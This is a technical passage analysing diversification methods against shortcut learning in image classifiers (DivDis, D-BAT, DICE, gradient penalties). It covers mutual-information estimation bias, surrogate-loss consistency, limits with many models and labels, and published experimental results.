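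However, an estimate of mutual information from a small batch tends to be too high. For example, two independent classifiers that each predict both labels equally often have zero mutual information. When it is estimated by counting their labels on a batch of two points, the estimate is zero if either classifier gives both points the same label. If each classifier gives the two points different labels, each prediction appears to determine the other, and the estimate is 0.69 nats. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average estimate is 0.17 nats. The average disagreement rate over the same batches is 0.5, which is correct.

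For larger batches, we can estimate the bias from Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the usual test of whether the rows and columns of a table are independent. When the table is close to independence, the estimated mutual information is about the chi-squared statistic divided by 2N, where N is the number of points. With K labels and truly independent predictions, the statistic averages about (K − 1)², the number of cells that can vary freely once the marginals are fixed. The upward bias is therefore about

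(K − 1)² / (2N) nats.

| Labels, K | Points, N | Approximate bias (nats) | Largest possible MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| 65 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 4.17 |

With 65 labels, as in Office-Home, the joint table has 4,225 cells. A batch of 64 points can fill at most 64 of them when each point counts towards one cell. The formula would give an impossible bias of 32 nats, so it no longer applies. An estimate from such a batch would be very weak evidence of whether the classifiers are independent.

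These figures assume that each prediction is counted as a single label. DivDis averages the predicted probabilities instead, so each point contributes to every cell of the table, and the table varies less between batches. With two labels and even marginals, averaging probabilities multiplies the bias by the average of (2p − 1)² for one head times the same average for the other, where p is the probability the head gives to one of the labels. If both heads always give their favoured label a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, and the bias for a batch of 16 falls from 0.03 to 0.013 nats. If both heads always give each label a probability of 0.5, the bias falls to zero.

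A drawback of this reduction is that heads can lower the bias, and so the loss, by becoming less confident. The effect is mild with two labels. In the balanced four-quadrant task with batches of 16, suppose the first head is certain of the horizontal boundary. By a rough calculation, the loss is then lowest when the second head gives the opposite label a probability of about 0.94 on ambiguous points, compared with 1 if data were unlimited.

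DivDis learned useful second classifiers while estimating mutual information from one batch at a time. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that computing mutual information requires all or a very large part of the unlabelled data, but this is too strong for tasks with two labels. A bias of 0.03 nats in a batch estimate is small compared with the 0.22 nats of mutual information between two copies of a classifier that is 90% confident.

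However, all the experiments by Lee and colleagues had only two or three labels, so they don't show that small batches would be enough for 65. The objection is much stronger with 65 labels, since even 10,000 points leave a noticeable bias in the mutual information between chosen labels. Averaging the joint table over many batches would help, though the older entries would come from earlier versions of the network.

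### When a lower loss doesn't mean more disagreement

An unbiased estimate of a surrogate loss is useful only if minimising the surrogate also achieves the original goal. Marchant and colleagues investigated this for losses that reward disagreement. The goal in their analysis is to maximise the disagreement discrepancy, which in D-BAT's case is

α × (disagreement with the first model on new data) − (error on source data).

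Rosenfeld and Garg's version sets α to 1 and, on source data, measures disagreement with the first model instead of error. Both versions minimise a surrogate loss equal to the cross-entropy on source data plus α times a smooth penalty for agreeing with the first model on new data.

A surrogate is Bayes consistent if bringing it towards its lowest possible value always brings the disagreement discrepancy towards its highest. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, so minimising an inconsistent surrogate can fail to maximise the discrepancy even under these ideal conditions.

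Marchant and colleagues prove that two published surrogates, one by Rosenfeld and Garg and one by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two labels. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan use disagreement to detect harmful changes in data. Their penalty takes −log of the probability that the second model gives to each label other than the one the first model predicts, and averages these values.

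The proof compares the best predictions under the surrogate and under the true objective, one input at a time. Suppose the first model gives an input its correct label, y, and let u be how common the input is in the source data, divided by α times how common it is in the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is higher if the second model also predicts y when u is above 1, and if it predicts a different label when u is below 1.

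The Ginsberg surrogate is lowest when the second model gives y a probability of u/(1 + u) and divides the rest equally among the other labels. With ten labels and u = 0.5, y gets a probability of 1/3 and each of the other nine labels gets 0.074. The second model therefore still predicts y, although disagreeing would give a higher disagreement discrepancy. More data can't correct this, because these probabilities already minimise the surrogate.

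The table shows the value of u at which the best prediction changes from disagreement to agreement.

| Labels | True objective | Rosenfeld and Garg | Ginsberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 65 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.016 |

When some inputs fall between the surrogate's value and 1, the second model disagrees less than it should. The theorem uses this mismatch to give a lower bound on the shortfall in disagreement discrepancy. The shortfall stays above zero even when the surrogate is at its minimum. With two labels there is no mismatch, and both surrogates are Bayes consistent.

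### The proposed replacement

Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − q) as a replacement. This is the penalty already compared with D-BAT's, but q is now the probability that the second model gives to the first model's label. Unlike the Ginsberg penalty, it doesn't require the remaining probability to be spread evenly. They state that it is Bayes consistent for any number of labels.

The proof works for two labels but appears to have a gap for three or more, because it assumes that a label with a probability below 0.5 can't be the model's top choice. With three labels, a model can give the first model's label a probability of q = 0.45 and the other two 0.275 each. At u = 0.82, this prediction minimises the new surrogate, which depends only on q. The model still agrees with the first one, although it should disagree whenever u is below 1. Predictions that do disagree, such as 0.45, 0.55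 and 0, have the same loss, so minimising it doesn't guarantee disagreement. One possible repair is to choose the most likely other label whenever q is below 0.5.

Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on 11 image benchmarks, with 130 combinations of data shift and trained model. The second model in each test was a linear layer added to the frozen first model. The new penalty gave a higher disagreement discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of cases. The highest possible discrepancy is unknown, so the tests don't show how close either penalty came to it.

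They then altered some of the new images to make the estimated error limits fail, using eight of the data sets and all three penalties. With no altered images, the new penalty gave the highest disagreement discrepancy in 87.5% of cases. With half the images altered, it did so in every case.

They also tested harmful shift detection on medical records with five levels of heart disease. They used five levels because the new penalty and the Ginsberg penalty are identical when there are only two labels. Each result comes from 500 repetitions. The AUC is the probability that the test scores a harmful shift higher than no shift.

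| New records available | AUC, Ginsberg penalty | AUC, new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The improvement is largest when there are few records. None of these experiments trained D-BAT, so they don't show whether the new penalty would produce better second classifiers.

### Whether the result covers D-BAT

D-BAT's loss has no general guarantee, but the inconsistency theorem doesn't cover it and so doesn't prove that it fails. When the first model is certain, the guarantee for two labels carries over to D-BAT. The two penalties also match with more labels if D-BAT groups all labels except the first model's choice, but then the gap in the proof matters.

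The same method of proof shows what happens with two labels when the first model is less than certain. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability p above 0.5. Minimising cross-entropy plus D-BAT's penalty at that input gives the second model a probability for the correct label of

q = u p / [(1 + u)(2p − 1)],

or 1 if this expression is larger than 1. The second model agrees with the first when q is above 0.5, which happens when u is above 2p − 1. The true objective changes at u = 1. If p = 0.9, the best prediction under D-BAT's loss changes at 0.8, so the second model agrees on inputs with u between 0.8 and 1 where the true objective requires disagreement. If p = 0.6, it changes at 0.2. D-BAT's loss is therefore not Bayes consistent in general, even with two labels.

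This mismatch matters less for D-BAT than for methods that use disagreement to estimate a limit on a model's error. It affects only inputs that also occur in the source data, where the second model keeps a correct label that it would lose under the true objective. Keeping that label may even make it a better classifier. On ambiguous inputs that never occur in the source data, complete disagreement is still best as long as the first model favours one label. Anyone who needs the guarantee on a two-label task can replace the first model's probabilities with its chosen label, which makes D-BAT's penalty identical to the consistent one.

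## More than two labels, more than two models

The two goals conflict most when there are two labels and two models. With more labels, independent classifiers already disagree on most points. If both predict each of K labels equally often, they agree on K × (1/K)² = 1/K of the points and disagree on the other 1 − 1/K.

| Labels, K | Disagreement if independent | Lowest MI if they always disagree (bits) | Highest possible MI (bits) |
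|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 65 | 98.5% | 0.02 | 6.02 |

Two classifiers that always disagree have zeros on the diagonal of their joint table. Their mutual information is lowest when the other K(K − 1) cells are equal, which gives log₂[K/(K − 1)]. With two labels, only two cells are left, so one classifier must always predict the opposite of the other, but with ten labels, a pair can disagree everywhere and still be almost independent.

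The two measures still conflict when one model permutes the other's labels. If the second model always predicts the digit after the first model's, with 0 after 9, the two disagree on every image. But each prediction determines the other, so their mutual information is 3.32 bits, the maximum. In Colored-MNIST, the shape and colour classifiers would form such a pair if every unlabelled digit had the colour that belongs to the next digit. With the random colours that Pagliardini and colleagues used, the two classifiers are independent, so their mutual information is zero, and they disagree on 90% of images, which is close to the maximum. In general, with K equally common labels, the best spurious ratio for mutual information is 1/K, which approaches 0, the best ratio for D-BAT, as K grows.

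This depends on the labels being about equally common. When one label dominates, as in the earlier example of scans, independent classifiers agree on most points.

Extra labels also make disagreement less informative. With two labels, a model that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, but with ten, eight of the nine other labels are also wrong. D-BAT's second model still classified most Colored-MNIST digits correctly, so it must have learned from the source data which shape goes with which label.

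### How D-BAT reduces many labels to two

Pagliardini and colleagues choose one label, y, and treat all the others as a single "not y". The penalty for agreeing is then

A = −log [ p₁(y)(1 − p₂(y)) + (1 − p₁(y)) p₂(y) ].

They take y to be either the first model's most likely label or the second's, and report that both versions performed well. The versions are identical with two labels but can differ a good deal with more. Suppose the first model is certain that a digit is a 3, while the second gives 3 a probability of zero, 5 a probability of 0.4, and spreads the rest over the other digits. The penalty is zero if y is 3, the first model's label, but 0.92 if y is 5, the second's. In the latter case, it falls only as the second model becomes more confident in 5.

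The second version can raise the penalty just as the models start to disagree. If the second model gives the labels 3 and 5 a probability of about 0.4 each, the penalty jumps from 0.51 to 0.92 when its top choice changes from 3 to 5. This jump does not affect gradient descent, which lowers the probability of 3 before the change and raises the probability of 5 after it, so both steps push towards disagreement.

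Grouping also counts two different wrong guesses as agreement if neither is y. If two models each spread their probability evenly over ten labels, random draws from the two would differ 90% of the time, but the expression in brackets is only 0.18.

The published algorithm for several models uses the newest model's top label, because it then has to group the labels only once for all the earlier models. (It numbers the models from 0 and divides the penalty for model m by m − 1, which is zero for the second model. Dividing by m gives the intended average.)

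DivDis needs no grouping, because mutual information is defined for a joint table of any size. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT on the 65 labels of Office-Home with ten combinations of network and pre-training. In the six combinations where ordinary training exceeded 40% accuracy, the best DivDis head scored 2 to 45 points lower than ordinary training, while D-BAT's second model scored between 0.1 points lower and 6.1 points higher. With the most accurate network, ordinary training scored 75.9%, D-BAT 79.2% and DivDis 70.7%.

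If mutual information is hard to estimate with 65 labels, that would explain this result. But the DivDis heads also share one network and train together, so the measure may not be the cause.

### Three models can't all disagree

With two labels, at least two of any three models must give the same answer. If k of M models predict 1 on an input, k(M − k) of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree on it. The number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the models split as evenly as possible.

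| Models, M | Disagreeing pairs, at most | All pairs | Highest average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 3/5 |
| 20 | 100 | 190 | 0.53 |

As the number of models grows, the maximum disagreement rate approaches 1/2, the rate for independent models with even marginals, so adding models also brings the two goals closer together. Three models whose pairs each disagree on 2/3 of the points have 0.08 bits of mutual information per pair, compared with 1 bit for two exact opposites. With K labels, up to K models can all disagree with one another at every point.

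D-BAT's loss has a further problem at three models. Suppose the first model is certain of label 1 and the second is certain of label 0, and let q be the probability that the third gives to label 1. Its penalty is −ln(1 − q) against the first model and −ln q against the second, so the average is

−½ ln[q(1 − q)].

This is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.69. At q = 0.99 it is 2.31, and it grows without limit as the third model becomes certain. Whichever label the third model picks, it disagrees with exactly one of the other two, so the preference for a 50/50 answer comes entirely from the surrogate loss and not from the number of disagreements.

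Suppose the data have three features that all predict the label in the source data but vary independently in the unlabelled data. The first two models each use a different feature, and a third model should learn the remaining one. The first two models disagree on half of the unlabelled points, and there D-BAT's loss pushes the third towards a 50/50 prediction. On a quarter of the points, all three features match, and the loss pushes the third model towards the wrong answer. The loss favours the right model only on the last quarter, where the first two features match and the third differs.

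### What pairwise independence misses

Mutual information suits this example better. The three correct classifiers are independent, so every pair has zero mutual information, and no classifier needs to give 50/50 answers.

Pairwise independence doesn't guarantee that a third model adds anything. For example, models A and B could be independent while C predicts the exclusive-or of their answers, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

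| Share of points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each pair of columns contains all four combinations of labels equally often, so all three pairs have zero mutual information. But A and B together determine C completely. The entropies of the three individual predictions add up to 3 bits, while their joint entropy is only 2 bits. The average disagreement rate doesn't reveal this dependence either, because it is 1/2, the same as for three fully independent models.

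A measure based on the joint table of all the models' predictions would detect the dependence, but with two labels and M models that table has 2^M cells, which is over a million for 20 models.

The source labels give some protection. On a source example with label 1, A and B both predict 1, so their exclusive-or is 0, which is wrong. A third model, C, therefore can't fit the source data just by computing the exclusive-or of A and B. It would also need some way to recognise source examples.

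Fitting the source data also limits pairwise independence. Three models that fit the source data all agree on unlabelled points that resemble it, and on the remaining, ambiguous points, at most 2/3 of the pairs disagree on average. If each model splits its predictions evenly between the two labels, independence requires an average of 1/2 of the pairs to disagree across the whole unlabelled set, so at least three quarters of the points must be ambiguous. Two models need only half the points to be ambiguous, so an unlabelled set that is ideal for two DivDis heads may contain too few ambiguous points for three.

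### Four features in one image

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a task with four features. Each image is a two-by-two collage of a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. Each part predicts the binary label perfectly in the source data, but the four parts vary independently in the unlabelled data. They tested the heads on each part separately and reported the best head's accuracy on each, where guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the upper bound they list.

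| Part of the image | Two heads | Four heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR photograph | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better on every part. Taking the best of four heads gives more chances than taking the best of two, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gain of almost nine points on house numbers. But even with one head available for each part, DivDis learned very little about the hardest part. Results were similar on higher-resolution collages, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.0% on house numbers but only from 51.7% to 52.7% on CIFAR photographs. A method by Teney and colleagues, which makes models respond to different changes in the input, reached 58.4% on the CIFAR photographs in the original collages, but it used 16 separate models.

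Lee and colleagues also trained 20 linear heads on the four-quadrant task. Together, the heads covered the range of straight boundaries that fit the source data, including the diagonal. That range is easy to cover because a single angle describes each boundary, which isn't true of image classifiers.

### Little gain from a third, fourth or fifth model

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two models. They tested this on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in the source data. For each method and data set, they took the second-best network they had tested and checked whether extra models could close the gap of 11 to 21 points between it and the best one.

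The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. The D-BAT figures are for the newest model and the DivDis figures are for the best head.

| Data set and method | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
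| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

On Waterbirds, D-BAT's later models were clearly worse than its second. This is consistent with the calculation for three models, since there are only two labels and the first two models may already disagree on most ambiguous photographs. On Office-Home, which has 65 labels, so every model can predict a different label, the later models were about as accurate as the second. But the two data sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

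The results are consistent with the collage experiment. The collages have four separate features, while Waterbirds has two obvious ones, the bird and the background. Once two models have learned these, a third has little left to learn.

Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, and the accuracy of the best head fell as the number of heads grew. They tentatively suggest that mutual information becomes hard to minimise with more than about eight heads because it is averaged over all pairs. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two identical heads with 1 bit of mutual information add only 0.0005 bits to the average. Each head also belongs to only 63 of those pairs, or 1/32 of the total, while its source loss keeps its full weight. The penalty therefore does very little to make any one head differ from the others unless the user raises its weight. Benoit and colleagues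 suggest penalising the largest value among the pairs instead of the average, but they did not test this. They thought D-BAT would need too much computation to run with so many models.

Extra models can still help if the aim is to average their predictions instead of choosing one. Pagliardini and colleagues compared ensembles of up to five models on Waterbirds and Office-Home, and the D-BAT ensembles were more accurate than ordinary ones.

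### Many different models can all be wrong

Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that a diverse set of models need not include an accurate one. For n unlabelled points and two labels, it describes a set of 2n − 1 models in which every pair disagrees on at least half of the points, yet no model is more than 50% accurate.

The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of 2n strings of n binary digits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Each string represents one model's predictions on the n points. For n = 4, the strings are

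0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1111, 1100, 1010 and 1001.

Suppose the true labels are 0000. The other seven strings each differ from the truth in at least two positions, so none is more than 50% accurate. (The second, third and fourth strings are the columns for A, B and C in the exclusive-or example.) If the true labels are different, flipping every string's digits in the positions where the true label is 1 turns 0000 into the truth. This leaves the number of differences between any two strings unchanged, so the other seven are still at most 50% accurate.

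The proposition is stated for any n, but Hadamard codes exist only for some values, including every power of two. It fails for three points, because at most four strings can differ from each other in at least two positions, and the proposition requires six. This doesn't affect its main point, since suitable values of n can be arbitrarily large.

A similar result holds for more than two labels. If the number of labels, q, is prime and the number of points, n, is a power of q, there are qn − 1 models, any two of which agree on at most 1/q of the points, and none is more accurate than guessing. With three labels and nine points, there are 26 such models.

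These results show that such sets exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They also assume that a model can give any labels to the unlabelled points, whatever it has learned from the source data. A real network is more likely to learn some labellings than others, and Benoit and colleagues conclude that diversification depends on this bias to find a model that generalises.

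## Different answers without different features

Pagliardini et al. and Lee et al. both want classifiers that use different features, but their losses depend only on the classifiers' predictions. A flexible network can therefore reduce either loss by changing its answers on the unlabelled data, without learning a new feature.

### Flipping all the answers, or half of them

Suppose the first classifier recognises only the background, and the unlabelled photographs include every combination of animal and background equally often. They also come from a different camera, whose slight colour cast makes them easy to tell from the source photographs. A second classifier could also use the background, but reverse its answer whenever it detects the colour cast. It would get every source label right and disagree with the first classifier on every unlabelled photograph.

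Mutual information would be high for this pair because each classifier's answer still determines the other's. The second classifier could bring it to zero by reversing its answer on only half of the new photographs, such as those that tilt slightly to the left. Any half will do if it is unrelated to the background, and a large enough network could memorise which photographs are in it.

The table compares these classifiers with the first one. The D-BAT penalty assumes that the first classifier is certain and the second is 99% confident.

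| Second classifier | Disagreement rate | MI (bits) | D-BAT penalty | Accuracy on the unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0 | 1 | 4.61 | 50% |
| Background, reversed on all new photographs | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Background, reversed on half of them | 0.5 | 0 | 2.31 | 50% |
| Animal (true) | 0.5 | 0 | 2.31 | 100% |

A second classifier that reverses every answer of the first has the best possible disagreement rate but the worst possible mutual information. One that reverses half of the answers has the best mutual information, but its D-BAT penalty is 2.31, worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50/50 everywhere.

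Using both measures together would not solve the problem, because the classifier that reverses half of its answers ties with the true one on both. With ten labels, a network could nearly satisfy both measures by shifting the first model's label by one to nine places, with the size of the shift depending on some irrelevant detail. The two models would then always disagree, but would have only 0.15 bits of mutual information.

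The source labels don't prevent any of this. In the earlier calculations, those labels limited D-BAT's disagreement because some unlabelled inputs also occurred in the source data. Here the colour cast separates the two sets completely, so even a very small penalty weight is enough to make reversing every answer the better solution.

Pagliardini and colleagues concede that D-BAT fails to promote different features when distinguishing the source data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning to use those features. A bad choice of unlabelled data can thus introduce another shortcut.

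The problem does not arise in the theorem about colour and shape because its inputs have only two features, C and S. Suppose each input also has a mark, M, which is 0 in the source data and 1 in the unlabelled data.

| C | S | M | Where it occurs | Model that predicts S | Model that predicts C, reversed if M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Source | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Source | 1 | 1 |
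| 1 | 0 | 1 | Unlabelled | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Unlabelled | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Both models have a D-BAT loss of zero, although one of them never uses S. They differ only on inputs that never appear in training. Which one a network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. A linear classifier can predict S, but it can't reproduce the other model's labels from C and M.

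### Evidence that the second model uses a new feature

A second model can be highly accurate on unlabelled data without using a new feature. If the first model is wrong about every unlabelled input, the second can get them all right by reversing the first model's answers. Balanced data give a better test. On the images that paired digits with garments or vehicles at random, a classifier that used only the digit would score about 50%. D-BAT's second model did much better, so it must have used the garment or the vehicle.

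The reversal trick would have been hard to learn from these images. The source and unlabelled images differed systematically only in how digits were paired with garments or vehicles, and a network can't detect a wrong pairing without recognising both items.

When the unlabelled images showed frogs and cats instead of vehicles, the second model could have recognised these images by their subject and reversed its answer for the digit. This may be why most of D-BAT's improvement disappeared. But a similar change to the garments lowered accuracy by only about six points, so unfamiliar subjects don't always lead to this shortcut.

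### What networks tend to learn

Many models can differ from one another without any of them being accurate, as with the Hadamard codes, so the result depends on which labellings a network learns most easily.

Benoit and colleagues measured this with an agreement score. They labelled a set of images with a classifier's own answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starting weights, and counted how often the two agreed on held-out images. A high score means the labelling follows a pattern that such networks reliably learn.

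The tests used classifiers from D-BAT and DivDis on Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The CIFAR-10 task divided the ten kinds into two groups of five, and in its source data an unrelated labelling always matched the true one. The networks had no pre-training. The accuracy given for Waterbirds is the lowest across the combinations of bird and background.

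| Labels | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random outside the source data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| From D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| From DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

A classifier that reversed the first model's answers on a random half of the points would have had random-looking labels and a low agreement score. The high scores rule this out, but they don't rule out reversals that depend on something visible, such as a colour cast, because new networks could learn that pattern too.

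The scores also show that a learnable pattern may not be the right one. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were only slightly better than guessing, and the Waterbirds classifiers had higher agreement scores than the true labels despite their poor accuracy. Pre-training on ImageNet changed which pattern the networks learned. The Waterbirds scores stayed high, at 0.86 for both methods, but D-BAT's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1%, and DivDis improved even more.

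### Architecture and pre-training

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pre-training on Office-Home and on the version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in the source data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for six of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. ViT (vision transformer) divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are methods for pre-training on images without using labels.

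| Network | Pre-training | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT | ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT | MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT | DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

The gap between the best and second-best combinations was about 11 points for D-BAT and 21 for DivDis. On Office-Home, the gaps were about 17 and 15 points. The best choice also changed with the data set. The ViT pre-trained with labels was the best network for both methods on Office-Home, but it did worse than ordinary training with DivDis on Waterbirds.

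A network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to how well it worked with D-BAT or DivDis. The MAE network scored highest on ImageNet but was never the best choice for either method. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet, yet DivDis reached only about 10% with it on Office-Home.

The Office-Home gaps may have little to do with diversity. With ordinary training, the best two networks were almost 15 points apart, so one of them was probably just much better at recognising household objects. Waterbirds provides stronger evidence. The three networks that did best with ordinary training were within six points of each other, but with D-BAT their accuracies ranged from 36.1% to 67.7% and their ranking reversed. Part of this range could come from tuning, since Benoit and colleagues tried only two penalty weights for D-BAT and three for DivDis.

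### Reversing which architecture succeeds

Another experiment by Benoit and colleagues shows that the best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. They compared a fully connected network (MLP) with ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, on the two-group CIFAR-10 task. They built the data using, for each architecture, a labelling that it learns more easily than the true one.

1. The source data, about 12,000 images, contained only images on which both easy labellings matched the true labels. Ordinary training should therefore lead each architecture to its own easy labelling.
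2. In one unlabelled set of about 24,000 images, the MLP's easy labelling was always wrong and ResNet-18's was right half the time.
3. In another unlabelled set, ResNet-18's easy labelling was always wrong and the MLP's was right half the time.

They trained D-BAT with each architecture on each set and tested it on held-out images of the same kind as the unlabelled ones.

| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet-18 |
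|---|---|---|
| MLP's easy labelling always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's easy labelling always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The source data were the same throughout, so the unlabelled data alone changed which architecture did better. D-BAT works best when the first model is wrong about every unlabelled input (r = 0), and each architecture met this condition on only one of the two sets. When Benoit and colleagues changed one set gradually into the other, the accuracies also changed gradually.

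The reversal was smaller when a ViT replaced the MLP. The ViT scored 76.4% on the set that suited it and 68.1% on the other, while ResNet-18 scored 79.0% on its own set and 58.1% on the ViT's.

Benoit and colleagues designed these labellings to exploit each architecture, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. They expect the same dependence with DivDis but tested only D-BAT. The high scores also don't prove that the second model learned the true classes, because it could have labelled those test images correctly by reversing the first model's answers, although the images had no obvious mark that would have made this easy.

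### Penalising similar gradients

Some methods compare what happens inside the models instead of their answers. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, use each model's input gradient, which is how much its score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models and an input x, the penalty is

δ = ∇g₁(x) · ∇g₂(x),

where g is the score of the label that each model predicts. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results, so it is large when both models respond to the same parts of the input in the same way. Training adds these products over all pairs of models to the usual source loss. The input can be the pixels themselves or the features from a pre-trained network.

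In the four-quadrant example, suppose every gradient has length 1. For the label 1, the horizontal classifier has the gradient (0, −1), since only x₂ affects its score. The dot product of this gradient with that of an identical classifier is 1. With the diagonal classifier's gradient, (0.71, −0.71), it is 0.71, and with the vertical classifier's gradient, (1, 0), it is 0. Tilting the boundary further would make the product negative but would also mislabel source points. The penalty therefore favours the true boundary, using only the source points and no unlabelled data.

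This penalty would also apply to the classifiers that reverse their answers on new photographs. These classifiers still rely on the background in source photographs, so their gradients there are similar to the first classifier's.

However, the gradient penalty can also miss models that make identical predictions. Suppose two pixels in a digit always have the same value, and each of two models reads only one of them. Their gradients are orthogonal, so the penalty is zero, although the models give the same answer on every image. Disagreement and mutual information would both detect this. Pagliardini and colleagues raise the same objection, that networks' gradients can be orthogonal in many ways while the networks encode identical information.

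Teney and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models one after another on collages of digits and other images. Each new model used another pixel of the same digit rather than a different part of the collage, even after a very large number of models. Training all the models together worked better, although Pagliardini and colleagues found simultaneous training unstable for D-BAT. Teney and colleagues also say that simple and complex features may not separate cleanly, so each model may use a mixture. They rely on training many models, up to 96, and choosing among them afterwards.

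They tried many other ways of comparing gradients. Cosine distance, which ignores the gradients' lengths, was no better than the plain dot product, and squaring the gradients did not work at all. They decided against comparing the models' internal activations directly because a network's internal channels can be reordered without changing its function, so a simple comparison could find a difference where there is none.

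Pagliardini and colleagues tested the gradient penalty with two models on images that stack a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9. With settings that kept ordinary accuracy near 100%, accuracy on images with a random top digit improved only slightly. With other settings, neither model learned either digit well. D-BAT's second model did well on both kinds of image. However, D-BAT also had unlabelled images with new pairings, and Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that two models may be too few for the gradient penalty.

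They also object to the fixed, pre-trained network that Teney and colleagues use to extract features. If that network has discarded a feature, no model trained on its output can recover the feature.

### DICE and information beyond the label

In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) train an ensemble to predict the same thing "for different reasons" by limiting the information that the models' features share. They reject diversity in predictions because forcing accurate models to disagree on labelled data makes the individual models worse.

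Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the features that two models extract from the same image, and let Y be its label. Minimising the mutual information I(Z₁; Z₂) would harm accuracy, because features that both reveal the label must have that information in common. DICE penalises only what they share beyond the label,

I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y),

the mutual information between the features among images with the same label. The full loss for two models is

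(1/β) [I(X; Z₁ | Y) + I(X; Z₂ | Y)] − [I(Y; Z₁) + I(Y; Z₂)] + δ I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y),

where X is the image, and β and δ are weights. The first bracket penalises details that don't help to predict the label, and the second rewards information about the label.

DivDis avoids the conflict with accuracy in another way, by measuring mutual information on separate unlabelled data. DICE's penalty needs labels, so it can't use such data directly.

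Features are long lists of numbers, so DICE can't count them in a joint table as DivDis does with predictions. Instead, it trains another network, a discriminator, to tell whether a pair of features came from one image or from two images with the same label. If the discriminator succeeds, the features must share some detail beyond the label, such as an object in the background. Let w be the probability the discriminator gives to "one image". DICE trains the models to minimise the average of ln[w/(1 − w)] over pairs that did come from one image. The logarithm is 0 when the discriminator can only guess (w = 0.5), and 1.39 when w = 0.8.

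On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five networks trained with DICE matched the accuracy of an ensemble of seven independently trained networks. This doesn't show that the DICE networks stopped using shortcuts, because a shared shortcut may still work on ordinary test images.

DICE has particular difficulty when a shortcut fits every source label. The table shows this for features with two equally common values, such as "grass" and "sand". When a feature makes errors, it makes them equally often for both labels.

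| Features of the two models | MI (bits) | MI given the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Same shortcut, always matches the label | 1 | 0 |
| Two different features, both always match | 1 | 0 |
| Same shortcut, matches 95% of the time | 1 | 0.29 |
| Two different features, each matches 95% of the time, with independent errors | 0.55 | 0 |

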